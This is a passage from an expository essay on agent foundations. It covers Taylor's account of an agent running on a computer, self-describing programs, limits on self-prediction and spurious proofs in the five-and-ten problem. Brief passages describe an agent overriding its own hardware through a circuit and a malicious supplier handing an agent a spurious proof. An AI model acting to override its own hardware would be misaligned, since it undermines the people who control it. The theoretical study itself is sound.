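*Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* doubts that this is falsification in the usual sense. Suppose you believe that a closed box contains a pear. If a reliable oracle tells you that you would see an apple if you looked, your belief is refuted without your opening the box. But learning that you would be seen turning the motor if you turned it does not refute "I will stop the motor". To refute that, you have to turn the motor, and then you have made the statement false instead of finding out that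 it was. This seems right, and it means that the statement may well be true of an agent that has no wish to defy it. The agent's ability to defy the statement rules out only that it holds as a law, whatever the agent decides.

### The two conditions

The function that matters most to an agent running on a computer C is the one C carries out. Suppose that C records its tape, counter, sensor readings and motor commands at every step, and that the agent can read this record. The agent can then test two hypotheses about C.

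One is that C follows a given specification, meaning a full set of rules for how each state leads to the next. The agent searches the record for a step that breaks the rules. It can check only states that C reaches. With the original program, cell 5 always holds the opposite of cell 4 when the motor instruction comes up, so a fault that appeared only when both cells held 1 would not show up in the record.

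The other hypothesis is "I effectively run on C". Taylor gives two ways in which it could turn out false:

- There is a policy the agent could adopt, and a time $t$, such that under this policy the agent observes one thing at $t$ and C's sensor registers another.
- There is a policy the agent could adopt, and a time $t$, such that under this policy the agent takes one action at $t$ and C puts out another.

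Write $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the agent's observation and action at time $t$, and $x_t$ and $y_t$ for C's sensor reading and motor command. All four may depend on the agent's policy $\pi$. The hypothesis survives if

$$o_t(\pi) = x_t(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad a_t(\pi) = y_t(\pi) \qquad \text{for every } \pi \text{ and } t$$

The words "every policy" matter because an agent that always turned its motor would match any computer whose motor was stuck on. The agent could expose the difference by stopping its own motor once. If it turned and stopped the motor in an irregular pattern for ten cycles, a computer issuing random commands would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the pattern.

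Taylor adds "effectively" because the conditions may not capture everything it means to run on a computer. They cover the interaction between the agent and its environment, but don't specify whether the agent's thoughts correspond to anything on the tape.

### Running on several computers

The conditions allow an agent to effectively run on more than one computer at once. If the engineer builds an exact duplicate of C and points its sensor at the same lamp, the duplicate will get the same readings and issue the same commands. An agent that effectively runs on C then effectively runs on the duplicate too. If someone covers the duplicate's sensor while the lamp is lit, the readings differ and the agent effectively runs on C alone.

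Taylor's follow-up, *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, applies this to an agent whose reward depends on what its duplicate does. The agent gets 10 if the duplicate cooperates, and a further 1 if C defects. An agent that believes it runs on C believes "if I cooperate, C cooperates". It can add "and so does the duplicate", because the duplicate starts in the same state, follows the same rules and has seen the same things. Cooperating is then worth 10 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates. Causal decision theory usually evaluates an action by supposing that something changed C's output and left the rest of the world alone. The duplicate's move then stays fixed, so defecting always appears to be worth 1 more. The theories disagree because Taylor's takes the agent's action to imply what both machines do, while causal decision theory changes only C's output.

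### Trying to get ahead of C

If an agent can refute "I will take action $f()$" by computing $f$ and doing something else, perhaps it can also refute "I effectively run on C" by computing what C will do and acting differently. Taylor looks for such a contradiction in several ways.

Unlike $f$, C may never halt, so the agent can't simply run it to the end. It has to choose a time, say step 18, and simulate C up to that point. But the agent runs on C, so the simulation uses C's own steps. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, an agent that starts at step 0 learns its motor command for step 18 at about step 180. By then it can change only its later actions. Even if each simulated step took one real step, the agent would learn the command too late to change it. In Taylor's account, the agent can't contradict its action because it can't know what the action is before taking it.

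The last part is too strong, because an agent might prove what it will do without simulating every step. Taylor acknowledges in a later essay, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, that an agent may become sure of its action before taking it. This does not bring the contradiction back. If the agent's program used such a conclusion to do the opposite, the conclusion would be false, so no sound method of proof could reach it before the agent acted.

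A faster computer outside C might do better. It could run a copy of C ahead of time, record what the copy does at step 18, and show C the result before step 18. But what C does may depend on what it is shown, so the copy must be shown the same thing. The outside computer must therefore set the copy's lamp before it has the result that the lamp is supposed to report. If it leaves the copy's lamp dark and then lights C's lamp to report the result, it has simulated a different course of events. The copy's sensor no longer matches the agent's observations, so by Taylor's conditions the agent does not effectively run on the copy.

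One can also pick the observation first. The computer scientist Gary Drescher gives an example in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. You may take a large transparent box alone, or take both it and a small box containing $1,000. A predictor has already simulated what you would do if you saw $1 million in the large box. If the simulated you took only that box, the predictor put $1 million in it. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty. Anyone inclined to defy the prediction by taking both boxes would have done so in the simulation too, and therefore sees an empty large box. The simulation is therefore accurate for everyone who does see the million.

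Taylor infers that if free will and determinism are compatible, it is because of limits on what the agent can know about its own next action.

### The circuit that overrides C

A philosophical worry about causes leads to a different test. If the agent effectively runs on C, a movement of the motor seems to have two causes, the agent's choice and C's command. C's command appears to be enough to explain the movement physically, so the agent's choice looks redundant.

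To separate the two, Taylor supposes that the agent interferes with C. At time $u$ it builds a circuit that will fix C's output at a later time $t$. For instance, at step 10 the agent uses the motor to close a switch, and the circuit behind the switch forces C's command at step 18 to be "stop". At step 18 the agent may choose to turn the motor, but C's command is still "stop".

The command at step 18 has only one cause. If the agent closes the switch, the cause is its decision at step 10. If it leaves the switch open, the cause is its decision at step 18. But closing the switch makes the agent's action differ from C's, so the hypothesis that the agent effectively runs on C is false. Taylor says the agent may still be said to run on C "with one exception", since their actions are identical at every other step.

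The conditions cover every policy the agent could adopt, including those it never adopts. An agent that can build the circuit therefore fails to run on C in the unqualified sense, even if it never builds it. It needs a separate exception for every step it could override, and an agent with tools and access to its own hardware could override a great many steps.

### The motor that reaches the tape

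A reader of Taylor's account raised a related case, in which the agent alters the tape to falsify a prediction of what will be on it. Suppose C runs its original program, whose four instructions never write to cell 7, and cell 7 starts at 0. According to the specification, a cell changes only when an instruction writes to it, so cell 7 should stay at 0 forever. But C's motor has an arm with a magnet on the end, and when the motor turns, the arm swings round and the magnet sets cell 7 to 1.

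With the lamp dark, C turns the motor at step 2 as usual. The magnet passes over the tape and changes cell 7 to 1. The prediction is false even though every instruction executed correctly.

The prediction described only the inner machine, which consists of the tape and the counter, takes its input from the sensor and sends its output to the motor. Its specification includes no way for the output to change the tape. The prediction should have described the larger machine, which also includes the motor, the arm and the magnet, and has the additional rule that cell 7 becomes 1 when the motor turns.

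| Lamp | Cell 7 after step 2 by the inner machine's rules | Cell 7 after step 2 by the larger machine's rules | Cell 7 in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C does not follow the inner specification, although a record made entirely with the lamp lit would not have shown this. C and its arm together do follow the larger specification. An agent that can choose whether to turn the motor can make the inner specification false whenever it likes, but it cannot use the arm to make the larger one false, because the larger one already includes everything the arm does.

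But the agent may still effectively run on C. No instruction in this program reads cell 7, so the magnet doesn't affect the sensor readings or motor commands, which are all that Taylor's conditions compare. Adding the overriding circuit to the specification makes the specification true, but the agent's choice and C's command still differ at step 18. A change to the machine can therefore make its specification false without ending the agent's identity with the machine, and where that identity has been lost, expanding the specification does not always restore it.

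Taylor's conditions apply less well when a magnet reaches cell 1 and changes an instruction. They assume that the agent can adopt a policy and keep to it, but here the arm would be changing the policy.

The larger specification could fail too, because someone could walk in with another magnet. The reader suggested that the agent might be both the small machine and a larger one that reads and modifies it, and that without security, the agent may be a Turing machine only in the sense that the whole universe is one. Security can be as simple as a steel cover that keeps the magnet away from the tape, which makes the inner specification true again. So an ordinary computer's rule table describes it correctly only while nothing outside the table can change the tape.

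### Objections to taking agency as basic

Taylor assumes from the outset that the agent can take any of several actions, and many of the objections concern that assumption.

In a comment on *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, a critic argued that the view from outside overrides the view from within. The critic's analogy was that someone who feels like a millionaire but has no money in the bank is not one, and in the same way someone who feels undetermined may be determined. Taylor replied that the two views are like reference frames in relativity, where observers can assign different speeds to the same object and all be right. The critic answered that relativity makes only some quantities relative, and determinism is not one of them because it is a property of the whole universe. Taylor then conceded that the word "determined" had been confusing and that "already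 happened" would be clearer. This concedes much of the dispute, because a determinist can agree that tomorrow's choice has not happened yet and still hold that today's facts settle it. Taylor's argument supports the more modest claim that an agent on a deterministic computer can treat its options as open without contradiction.

The reader who brought up the pear also questioned whether refutation needs agency at all. An agent in a deterministic universe can drop a heavy and a light weight, see them land together, and refute the theory that heavy things fall faster, even if it could not have done anything else. To call a theory refutable, we only need to be able to say what would count against it if someone ran the experiment. Taylor thought the two positions were nearly the same, because choosing an experiment that separates two theories involves considering several options. The reader's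 argument seems stronger. But it relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen in a case that may not occur, and Taylor had hoped to explain such claims by what agents are able to do.

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* contains a harder problem, which Taylor raised. A robot reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and necessarily gets X. If the robot could have taken action Y, then A could have returned Y, which is logically impossible. This is a problem for the definition of "effectively runs on", which refers to every policy the agent could adopt, even though C with a given program has only one.

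Taylor considers two ways out. The first is that there may be no fact about what would have happened, only an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do and reasons "if I take Y, then ...". The agent then has options only while it is uncertain what it will do, and loses them once it has computed enough. The second is that the robot would have found different code, B, if it had been going to take Y. A commenter objected that the second proposal can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose that going left has always given a reward of 10 and going right a reward of 5. A program that went right despite this experience might be likely only in a very different world, perhaps one where going right gives 100, and the agent might go right because it expects that reward. Taylor has since said that this proposal works less well than it first seemed to.

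*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (2025) also describes the agent from its own point of view, but with a requirement called austerity, under which the agent need not consider events it thinks impossible. It must still be able to represent every proposition it can entertain, including those about itself. If such an agent were certain of its program and of what the program would do, it would not have to consider what would happen if it did something else.

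Taylor calls the account near-solipsistic because it has one agent forming hypotheses about everything and doesn't yet define what another agent would be. A search for paradoxes found none, but Taylor doesn't claim to have proved the account consistent.

### Drescher's choice machines

Drescher imagines a program that simulates a world with an agent in it. The starting state and the rules determine everything that happens there. The agent has fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left, and because it prefers the fruit, it moves right. For Drescher, that process is choosing. The result was fixed in advance, but so is the result of adding up a list of numbers, and the addition still takes place. Clark (2006), reviewing Drescher's book *Good and Real*, quotes a similar comparison with a motor, which still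 exerts force even if its motion was predetermined.

Machine C does not choose by this standard, although it can falsify any prediction it receives in time. None of its programs so far compares what would happen if the motor turned with what would happen if it stopped. A version of C that stored the expected reward of each option in two cells, and turned the motor only if the value for turning was higher, would be a very simple choice machine.

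Drescher adds that "inalterability does not imply futility". A simulated agent that stood still because the future was fixed would go hungry, and its decision to stand still would be part of that fixed future. Taylor rejects the word "inalterably", since the future isn't settled yet from the agent's position. A commenter on the talk objected to the word on logical grounds, arguing that determinism rules out a different action given the same laws and past, but doesn't make that action impossible in itself.

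Taylor doesn't expect the two views to differ about the result of any experiment, but they differ in who can apply their tests. The engineer can apply Drescher's test by reading C's program and looking for the comparison of options. Only the agent can apply Taylor's test, because it has to compare its own observations and actions with C's record.

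## How a machine can hold a complete description of itself

If machine C copies cells 0 to 3 into cells 4 to 7, the second half of its tape describes the first half, but nothing on the tape describes the second half. A longer tape would have room for a copy of the copy, but then nothing would describe that new copy. This makes it seem that no machine can hold a full description of itself, because the description would have to include itself.

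A description can be complete without listing every cell. "Cells 0 to 3 hold these four instructions, and cells 4 to 7 hold the same four" describes all eight cells but lists the contents of only four. Programs that print themselves use the same idea.

### A program that prints itself

Programmers call a program that takes no input and prints its own complete text a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. C could find out its program by reading cells 0 to 3, but a quine works even on a machine that cannot look at its own rules. Here is one in English:

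> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction reproduces the original line exactly. The words outside the quotation marks are the instruction, and the words inside are the text it applies to. The quoted words don't need to contain a quotation of themselves, because following the instruction produces it.

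Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, builds the same thing out of Turing machines. Write $\langle M\rangle$ for the code of machine $M$, the string that spells out its rules. The construction needs two simple tools:

- Print takes any text $x$ and outputs the code of a machine $P_x$ that does nothing except write $x$.
- Pipe takes the codes of two machines and outputs the code of a machine that runs the first and feeds its output to the second.

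Machine $B$ combines the tools. Given any code $\langle M\rangle$, it outputs the code of "$P_{\langle M\rangle}$, then $M$". Let $A$ be the machine that writes $\langle B\rangle$, and let $Q$ be "$A$, then $B$". When $Q$ runs:

1. $A$ writes $\langle B\rangle$ on the tape.
2. $B$ reads $\langle B\rangle$ and uses Print to work out the code of a machine that writes $\langle B\rangle$. That machine is $A$.
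3. $B$ uses Pipe to join the code of $A$ to the code of $B$, which is already on the tape, and outputs the code of "$A$, then $B$".

The output is $\langle Q\rangle$. There is no endless series of copies, because $A$ contains the code of $B$, but $B$ reconstructs the code of $A$ from what $A$ wrote instead of containing it.

### Kleene's second recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own code than print it. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that it can use the code in any computation at all. Give every program a number $e$ that encodes it, and let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program $e$ computes. Kleene's second recursion theorem is that for every computable function $f(e, x)$ there is a program $z$ such that, for every input $x$,

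$$\varphi_z(x) = f(z, x)$$

Here $f$ specifies what to do with a program and an input, and $z$ does this with itself as the program. If computing $f(z,x)$ never ends, neither does running $z$ on $x$.

In an example from Hadzilacos, $f(e,x)$ is 1 if $x$ is 0, and otherwise $x$ times the output of program $e$ on $x-1$. If $e$ always outputs 3, then $f(e,x)$ is $3x$ for every $x$ above 0. By the theorem, there is also a program $z$ that computes factorials by using its own code as $e$. On input 3, $z$ runs that code on 2, which requires running it on 1 and then on 0, and the result is $3 \times 2 \times 1 \times 1 = 6$.

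The proof takes one line, which Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, gives in modern notation. It relies on a computable function $S$ that builds an input into a program. If program $e$ takes two inputs, $S(e, y)$ is the number of a program that has $y$ built in as the first and waits for the second, so $\varphi_{S(e,y)}(x) = \varphi_e(y, x)$. Now choose $e$ to be a program that computes $f(S(t,t), x)$ from the inputs $t$ and $x$, and let $z = S(e,e)$. Then

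$$\varphi_z(x) = \varphi_e(e, x) = f(S(e,e), x) = f(z, x)$$

Building $e$ into itself serves the same purpose as giving $\langle B\rangle$ to $B$ in the quine. Moschovakis reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just fiddled around.

The theorem also helps answer Popper's objection that a machine's description of itself keeps changing what it has to describe. The machine can hold a description of its rules and starting state. If it is deterministic and isolated, every later state follows from these, including its states while reading the description.

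### Wentworth's model of a machine in its world

An agent also needs a description of its surroundings. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, argues in *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* that it is not hard to write down a model of a world that contains that same model. His example is a Turing machine that, at every step, receives some input bits and random bits and produces some output bits.

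Let $T_t(i)$ be the contents of cell $i$ at step $t$, $H_t$ the state of the head, including its position $p_t$, and $I_t$, $R_t$ and $O_t$ the input, random and output bits. In slightly simplified form, the model is

$$T_{t+1}(i) = \begin{cases} w(H_t, T_t(i)) & \text{if } i = p_t \\ T_t(i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$H_{t+1} = h(H_t,\, T_t(p_t),\, I_t,\, R_t), \qquad O_t = o(H_t)$$

In the tape equation, only the scanned cell changes. The head's next state depends on its present state, the scanned cell and the incoming bits, and the output depends only on the head. Further equations of the same kind can describe the rest of the world, which supplies $I_t$ and may react to earlier outputs. Each equation can give probabilities instead of a definite value. The probability of a history is then the product of the probabilities of its individual updates.

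These equations are finite, but they cover a history of any length, much as the rule "the $n$th even number is $2n$" covers all the even numbers. To find out what cell 7 holds at step 20, a program applies the equations only as far as step 20. Programmers call this lazy evaluation, which means computing a value only when something needs it. Because the equations are finite, they also fit on the machine's starting tape. They have to describe that tape, which contains them, and the quine construction makes this possible.

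Machine C's four binary cells still cannot hold a separate pattern for each of the 32 states of the cells and the lamp. Wentworth's machine stores a rule for generating the states of its world instead of the states themselves, which works if the world has a short enough description. Suppose the next room contains a million switches in random positions. Almost no arrangement of them has a description much shorter than a million bits, so a smaller machine has to use probabilities.

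### The machine's first non-null output

A diagonal argument might still seem to break the model. Suppose the output has two bits. It is 00, the null output, until the machine finishes its computation, and then it is 10 for "zero" or 11 for "one". Wentworth considers a program that works out which value its own first non-null output is less likely to have, and then outputs that value. In symbols, it looks for

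$$t^* = \min\{t : O_t \neq 00\}, \qquad \text{then outputs} \quad \arg\min_{v}\, P(O_{t^*} = v)$$

Suppose the program doesn't use the random bits and concludes that "zero" is less likely. The machine then outputs 10, its first non-null output, so "zero" was certain and the conclusion was wrong. Concluding that "one" is less likely fails in the same way. A program that reasons correctly therefore never reaches a conclusion, and the output stays at 00 forever.

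In that case there is no $t^*$, so the query is about a variable that doesn't exist. Even an observer outside the machine with unlimited computing power could not answer it. The model still works, because its equations give the correct output, 00, for every particular step. Wentworth also mentions a machine that consistently outputs "zero" or "one" with probability ½ each, though this would take a different method of reasoning.

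A modified version of the program works out its output at step 1,000 and then switches to a different output. If it finished before step 1,000, switching would make its result false, so a program that reasons correctly cannot finish by then. The output at step 1,000 is still 00, but the program can only work this out afterwards. The query is well defined here, and a faster computer outside the machine could answer it in advance by applying the equations 1,000 times.

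A machine with a complete description of itself may still be unable to answer a question about itself. The question may have no answer, it may have one that no general method can find, or the answer may come too late. Wentworth concludes that the main problem for embedded agents is extending the range of queries they can answer, rather than representing themselves. He leaves open which queries an agent needs to answer, since that depends on its decision theory. An agent that compares its options has to consider its own outputs, so it may need to answer some of these hard questions about itself.

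### Answers that no general method can find

Every program either stops on a given input or runs forever, but no program can correctly determine which in every case. The halting argument, which Gijsbers applied to prediction, relies on a program that examines its own code and does the opposite of the verdict on whether it will stop. The recursion theorem shows how to construct such a program.

Suppose a program $D$ is meant to decide whether any program $e$ stops on input $x$. Let $f(e,x)$ loop forever if $D$ outputs "stops" for $e$ and $x$, and stop if $D$ outputs "runs forever". By the recursion theorem, there is a program $z$ that does the same thing on each input $x$ as $f(z,x)$. So $z$ stops on $x$ exactly when $D$ outputs "runs forever" for $z$ and $x$, which means $D$ is wrong about $z$.

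No single method can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but a program can still be right about $z$. It is easy to write one program that always prints "stops" and another that always prints "runs forever", and one of them is right about $z$.

Rice's theorem extends the argument to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a program could always determine whether another program outputs 1 on at least one input. One could then write a program that applies this test to its own code, never outputs 1 if the result is "yes", and outputs 1 if the result is "no".

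Hadzilacos uses the recursion theorem in a similar way to prove that no program can list exactly the machines that are the shortest for their task. If such a program existed, a machine $R$ could run it until it listed a machine longer than $R$, and then do whatever that machine does. But then $R$ would be a shorter machine for the same task. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ in AIXI's prior is uncomputable for a closely related reason.

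These results require memory without a fixed limit, which real computers don't have. With $n$ bits of state, an isolated deterministic machine must stop or begin to repeat itself within $2^n$ steps. A larger computer can find out which by running it for that long. With 300 bits, however, this takes up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps, which is too many to run in practice.

### Answers that come too late

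An agent that runs on C cannot get ahead of C by simulating it, because the simulation uses C's own steps. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, has proved a more general result about universes that contain computers. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, divides a universe into a computer with memory $n$ and an environment with state $w$. Time passes in steps, and a function $g$ gives the later state of both parts:

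$$g(\Delta t, w_0, n_0) = (w_{\Delta t}, n_{\Delta t})$$

Wolpert assumes that the universe is deterministic, that $g$ is computable and that the environment has finitely many states. The computer must be able to run any program and extend its memory whenever it needs to. It starts with only its program and gets its data from the environment. Applying the recursion theorem to $g$ then gives, for every $\Delta t$, a starting program $n^*$ such that

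$$\varphi_{n^*}(w_0) = g(\Delta t, w_0, n^*) \qquad \text{for every } w_0$$

A computer that starts with $n^*$ eventually stops, and its memory then holds the state of the whole universe at time $\Delta t$, including its own state at that time.

The result always arrives after $\Delta t$. If the computer finished by $\Delta t$ and kept the result, its memory $n_{\Delta t}$ would be a record of the pair $(w_{\Delta t}, n_{\Delta t})$. A record that writes out both parts is longer than $n_{\Delta t}$ alone, so $n_{\Delta t}$ would have to be longer than itself. In this sense, a machine cannot contain its own description. Its memory cannot hold a written-out copy of everything, itself included, as it is at that moment, but it can hold a copy of everything as it was at an earlier moment.

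The delay also keeps the number of nested simulations finite at any moment, even though each simulated computer eventually runs a simulation of its own. Suppose each simulated step takes ten real ones. After 1,000 real steps, the simulation has reached step 100, the simulation inside it has reached step 10, and the one inside that has reached step 1.

Wolpert infers that we might be in a simulation that we ourselves are running, in which case there would be two identical instances of us, both equally real. The theorem doesn't show that we are, and Wolpert doesn't assume that our universe meets the theorem's conditions or that its laws allow such a computer. The definition of simulation is also weaker than the word suggests, because the computer only has to produce the state at one chosen time. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer only counts until $\Delta t$, so that its own state at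 $\Delta t$ is easy to write down, and then calculates what the environment was like at that time. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating. The claim that such a calculation contains a second instance of us also depends on a view about personal identity, which isn't part of the mathematics.

### What a machine can measure from inside

The programs so far had their self-descriptions built in, but a machine that had to discover its state by observation would face a further limit. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic.

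In a classical system, an observer that is part of the whole cannot distinguish all of the whole's states. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, so at least two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state. For example, C's four binary cells have 16 possible states, but the cells and the lamp together have 32.

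C can still learn whether the lamp is lit by copying the sensor reading into cell 4. But C then relies on cell 4 matching the lamp, which it does in only 16 of the 32 states. If the sensor failed, C could be in one of the other 16 states, and nothing in its cells would show this.

Breuer's theorem does not conflict with the recursion theorem, because a quine contains a description of one machine, whereas Breuer's observer would need a different internal state for every state the whole system could be in. Breuer's theorem also does not apply to an outside observer with enough memory. Aerts's *Undecidable classical properties of observers* uses a diagonal argument to reach a similar conclusion, that every observer has some property with a definite yes-or-no answer that it cannot observe perfectly. The argument assumes that an observer who can test for a property can also swap the roles of "yes"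 and "no".

Wolpert had earlier applied the diagonal step to prediction, observation and memory all at once. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), an inference device is a pair of functions $(X, Y)$ of the complete history $u$ of the universe. $X(u)$ is how someone sets the device up, including the question they put to it, and $Y(u)$ is its conclusion, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to "does $\Gamma$ equal $\gamma$?":

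$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma\big)$$

No device can infer every yes-or-no quantity. For example, a device cannot infer the opposite of its own conclusion, $\Gamma = -Y$. A correct answer to "does $\Gamma$ equal 1?" would require $Y = -Y$, which is impossible when $Y$ is 1 or −1. A later review of this work, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), describes the proofs as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

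For example, suppose C answers questions with its motor, turning it for "yes" and keeping it still for "no". Someone asks C to answer, at step 18, whether the motor is standing still at that step. If C turns the motor, it has answered "yes", which is wrong because the motor is moving. If C keeps the motor still, it has answered "no", which is also wrong because the motor is standing still.

The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum theory or limited computing power, and it would still hold if someone had written the correct answer into the device's program beforehand. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". One limit is that the definition requires a device to answer every question with "yes" or "no", so it cannot decline. Another is that the theorem guarantees only one quantity that a given device cannot infer, and this may be as contrived as the question about C's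 motor. The device might still predict an eclipse, or even most of its own behaviour. Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity there is a possible device that infers it. For example, a second machine that watches C's motor and answers with its own motor can correctly report whether C's is standing still.

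## What an agent can prove about its own program

To choose between actions, an agent has to work out what each would lead to. If it has its own source code and a program that describes its surroundings, it can try to prove a statement of the form "if I do this, I get that" for each action, then take the action with the best result. But the agent's program can produce only one of these actions, and true statements about the others can lead the agent to choose badly.

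### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Write $A$ for the value of the bill it takes and $U$ for the amount it ends up with. The program for the surroundings pays 5 if $A = 5$ and 10 if $A = 10$. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent this program:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if $A = 5$ then $U = x$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10.
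2. If the search finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. The recursion theorem allows the agent's program to refer to its own code.

Step 2 looks harmless, since the ten is plainly worth more. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, because it finds a proof of this statement:

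$$S: \quad (A = 5 \rightarrow U = 5) \ \text{ and } \ (A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0)$$

In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the agent doesn't take the ten, "if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$" is true because its first half is false. "If $A = 10$ then $U = 1{,}000{,}000$" is true for the same reason. So a proof of $S$ makes the agent take the five, and taking the five makes $S$ true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although none of its steps is wrong. The agent's mistake is to use $S$ to predict what it would get if it took the ten.

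So far we know only that $S$ would be true if the agent proved it. To see why the agent can prove it, we need a theorem from logic.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that amounts to "I am provable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable in arithmetic" and $\vdash P$ for "arithmetic proves $P$". Everything that arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true, so $\Box P \rightarrow P$ holds for every $P$. But arithmetic can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway:

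$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \ \text{ then } \vdash P$$

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$, meaning that $P is true if it is provable, then it can prove $P$. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so it meets this condition and is provable. If $P$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ amounts to "arithmetic is consistent", and the theorem gives Gödel's result that arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

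The Open Logic Project introduces the proof with a joke. Let $X$ be the sentence "if $X$ is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that $X$ is true. Then, by what $X$ states, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if $X$ is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what $X$ states. So $X$ is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" and Santa Claus with $P$. It starts from a sentence $X$ provably equivalent to $\Box X \rightarrow P$.

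1. Suppose $X$ is provable. Then $\Box X \rightarrow P$ is provable too.
2. If $X$ is provable, arithmetic can also prove $\Box X$, by checking the proof.
3. From these two results, $P$ is provable. Since arithmetic proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, it follows that $P$.
4. This establishes $\Box X \rightarrow P$, which is equivalent to $X$. So $X$ is provable, and therefore $P$ holds.

All four steps can be carried out in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves $P$.

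In the five-and-ten problem, $P$ is the statement $S$. If $S$ is provable, a long enough search finds the proof, the agent takes the five, and $S$ is true. That argument relies only on the two programs, so the agent can carry it out in arithmetic and prove $\Box S \rightarrow S$. By Löb's theorem, $S$ is provable, so the agent takes the five. It never finds out what the ten would have paid, so neither further thought nor experience corrects the error.

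Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged this agent slightly, by having it take the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. One could instead build an agent that takes whichever bill is favoured by the first proof it finds about both. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short. If we replace the program for the surroundings with a more complicated one that provably does the same thing, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

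An agent that gets its proofs from someone else is in even more danger. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof that some action is best, checks it, and takes the action if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier can give the agent a spurious proof, and checking won't protect the agent because the proof is valid.

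### The rule of defying proofs about oneself

Vladimir Nesov found a rule that blocks spurious proofs: if the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it takes that action. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds the rule into an agent with an oracle, an imaginary device that settles whether any given statement has a proof. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations.) The agent has three steps:

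1. If there is a proof that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The program for the surroundings is enough to prove that taking the ten yields 10. Suppose there were also a proof that taking the ten yields 0. Together, the two proofs would show that the agent does not take the ten. By step 1 the agent would then take it, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, there is no proof that taking the ten yields 0. The agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the ten.

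Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. Machine C defeats predictions the engineer shows it, whereas this agent is set to defeat predictions it derives about itself. A proof that the agent takes the ten would also prove that it does not take the five, and the agent would then take the five, contradicting the proof. A sound system therefore has no proof of either choice, so the agent never has to defeat a prediction, even though its program determines the choice completely. An outsider who assumes arithmetic is sound can easily prove that the agent takes the ten. The agent cannot use that argument, because arithmetic does not prove its own soundness.

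The rule has drawbacks, several of which Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with known search order*. The agent deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its program would keep the rule or delete it. No ordinary program can carry out step 1 exactly, because no program can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. A program could search only for proofs up to a certain length, as in an earlier version that Slepnev mentions, but its behaviour would then depend on an arbitrary limit.

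Still, Benson-Tilsen proves that one simple class of agents needs something like the rule. These agents have the oracle and know everything about their surroundings. For each action, they test the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first provable one.

Suppose such an agent tests the value 5 first for the five and the value 0 first for the ten. If there is a proof that the agent does not take the ten, then "taking the ten yields 0" is also provable. The agent then records 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and takes the five. So if there is a proof that it does not take the ten, it does not take the ten, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore takes the five. The argument works because the agent knows its own search order.

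The argument fails if the agent first tests a payoff higher than any real one. A proof that it does not take the ten would then make it record that impossibly high payoff for the ten, and take it. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only testing order sure to lead to the best action, whatever the payoffs, starts at least as high as the highest possible payoff for every action. This works much like Nesov's rule, because an action the agent provably does not take becomes the most attractive.

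### Uncertainty and random exploration

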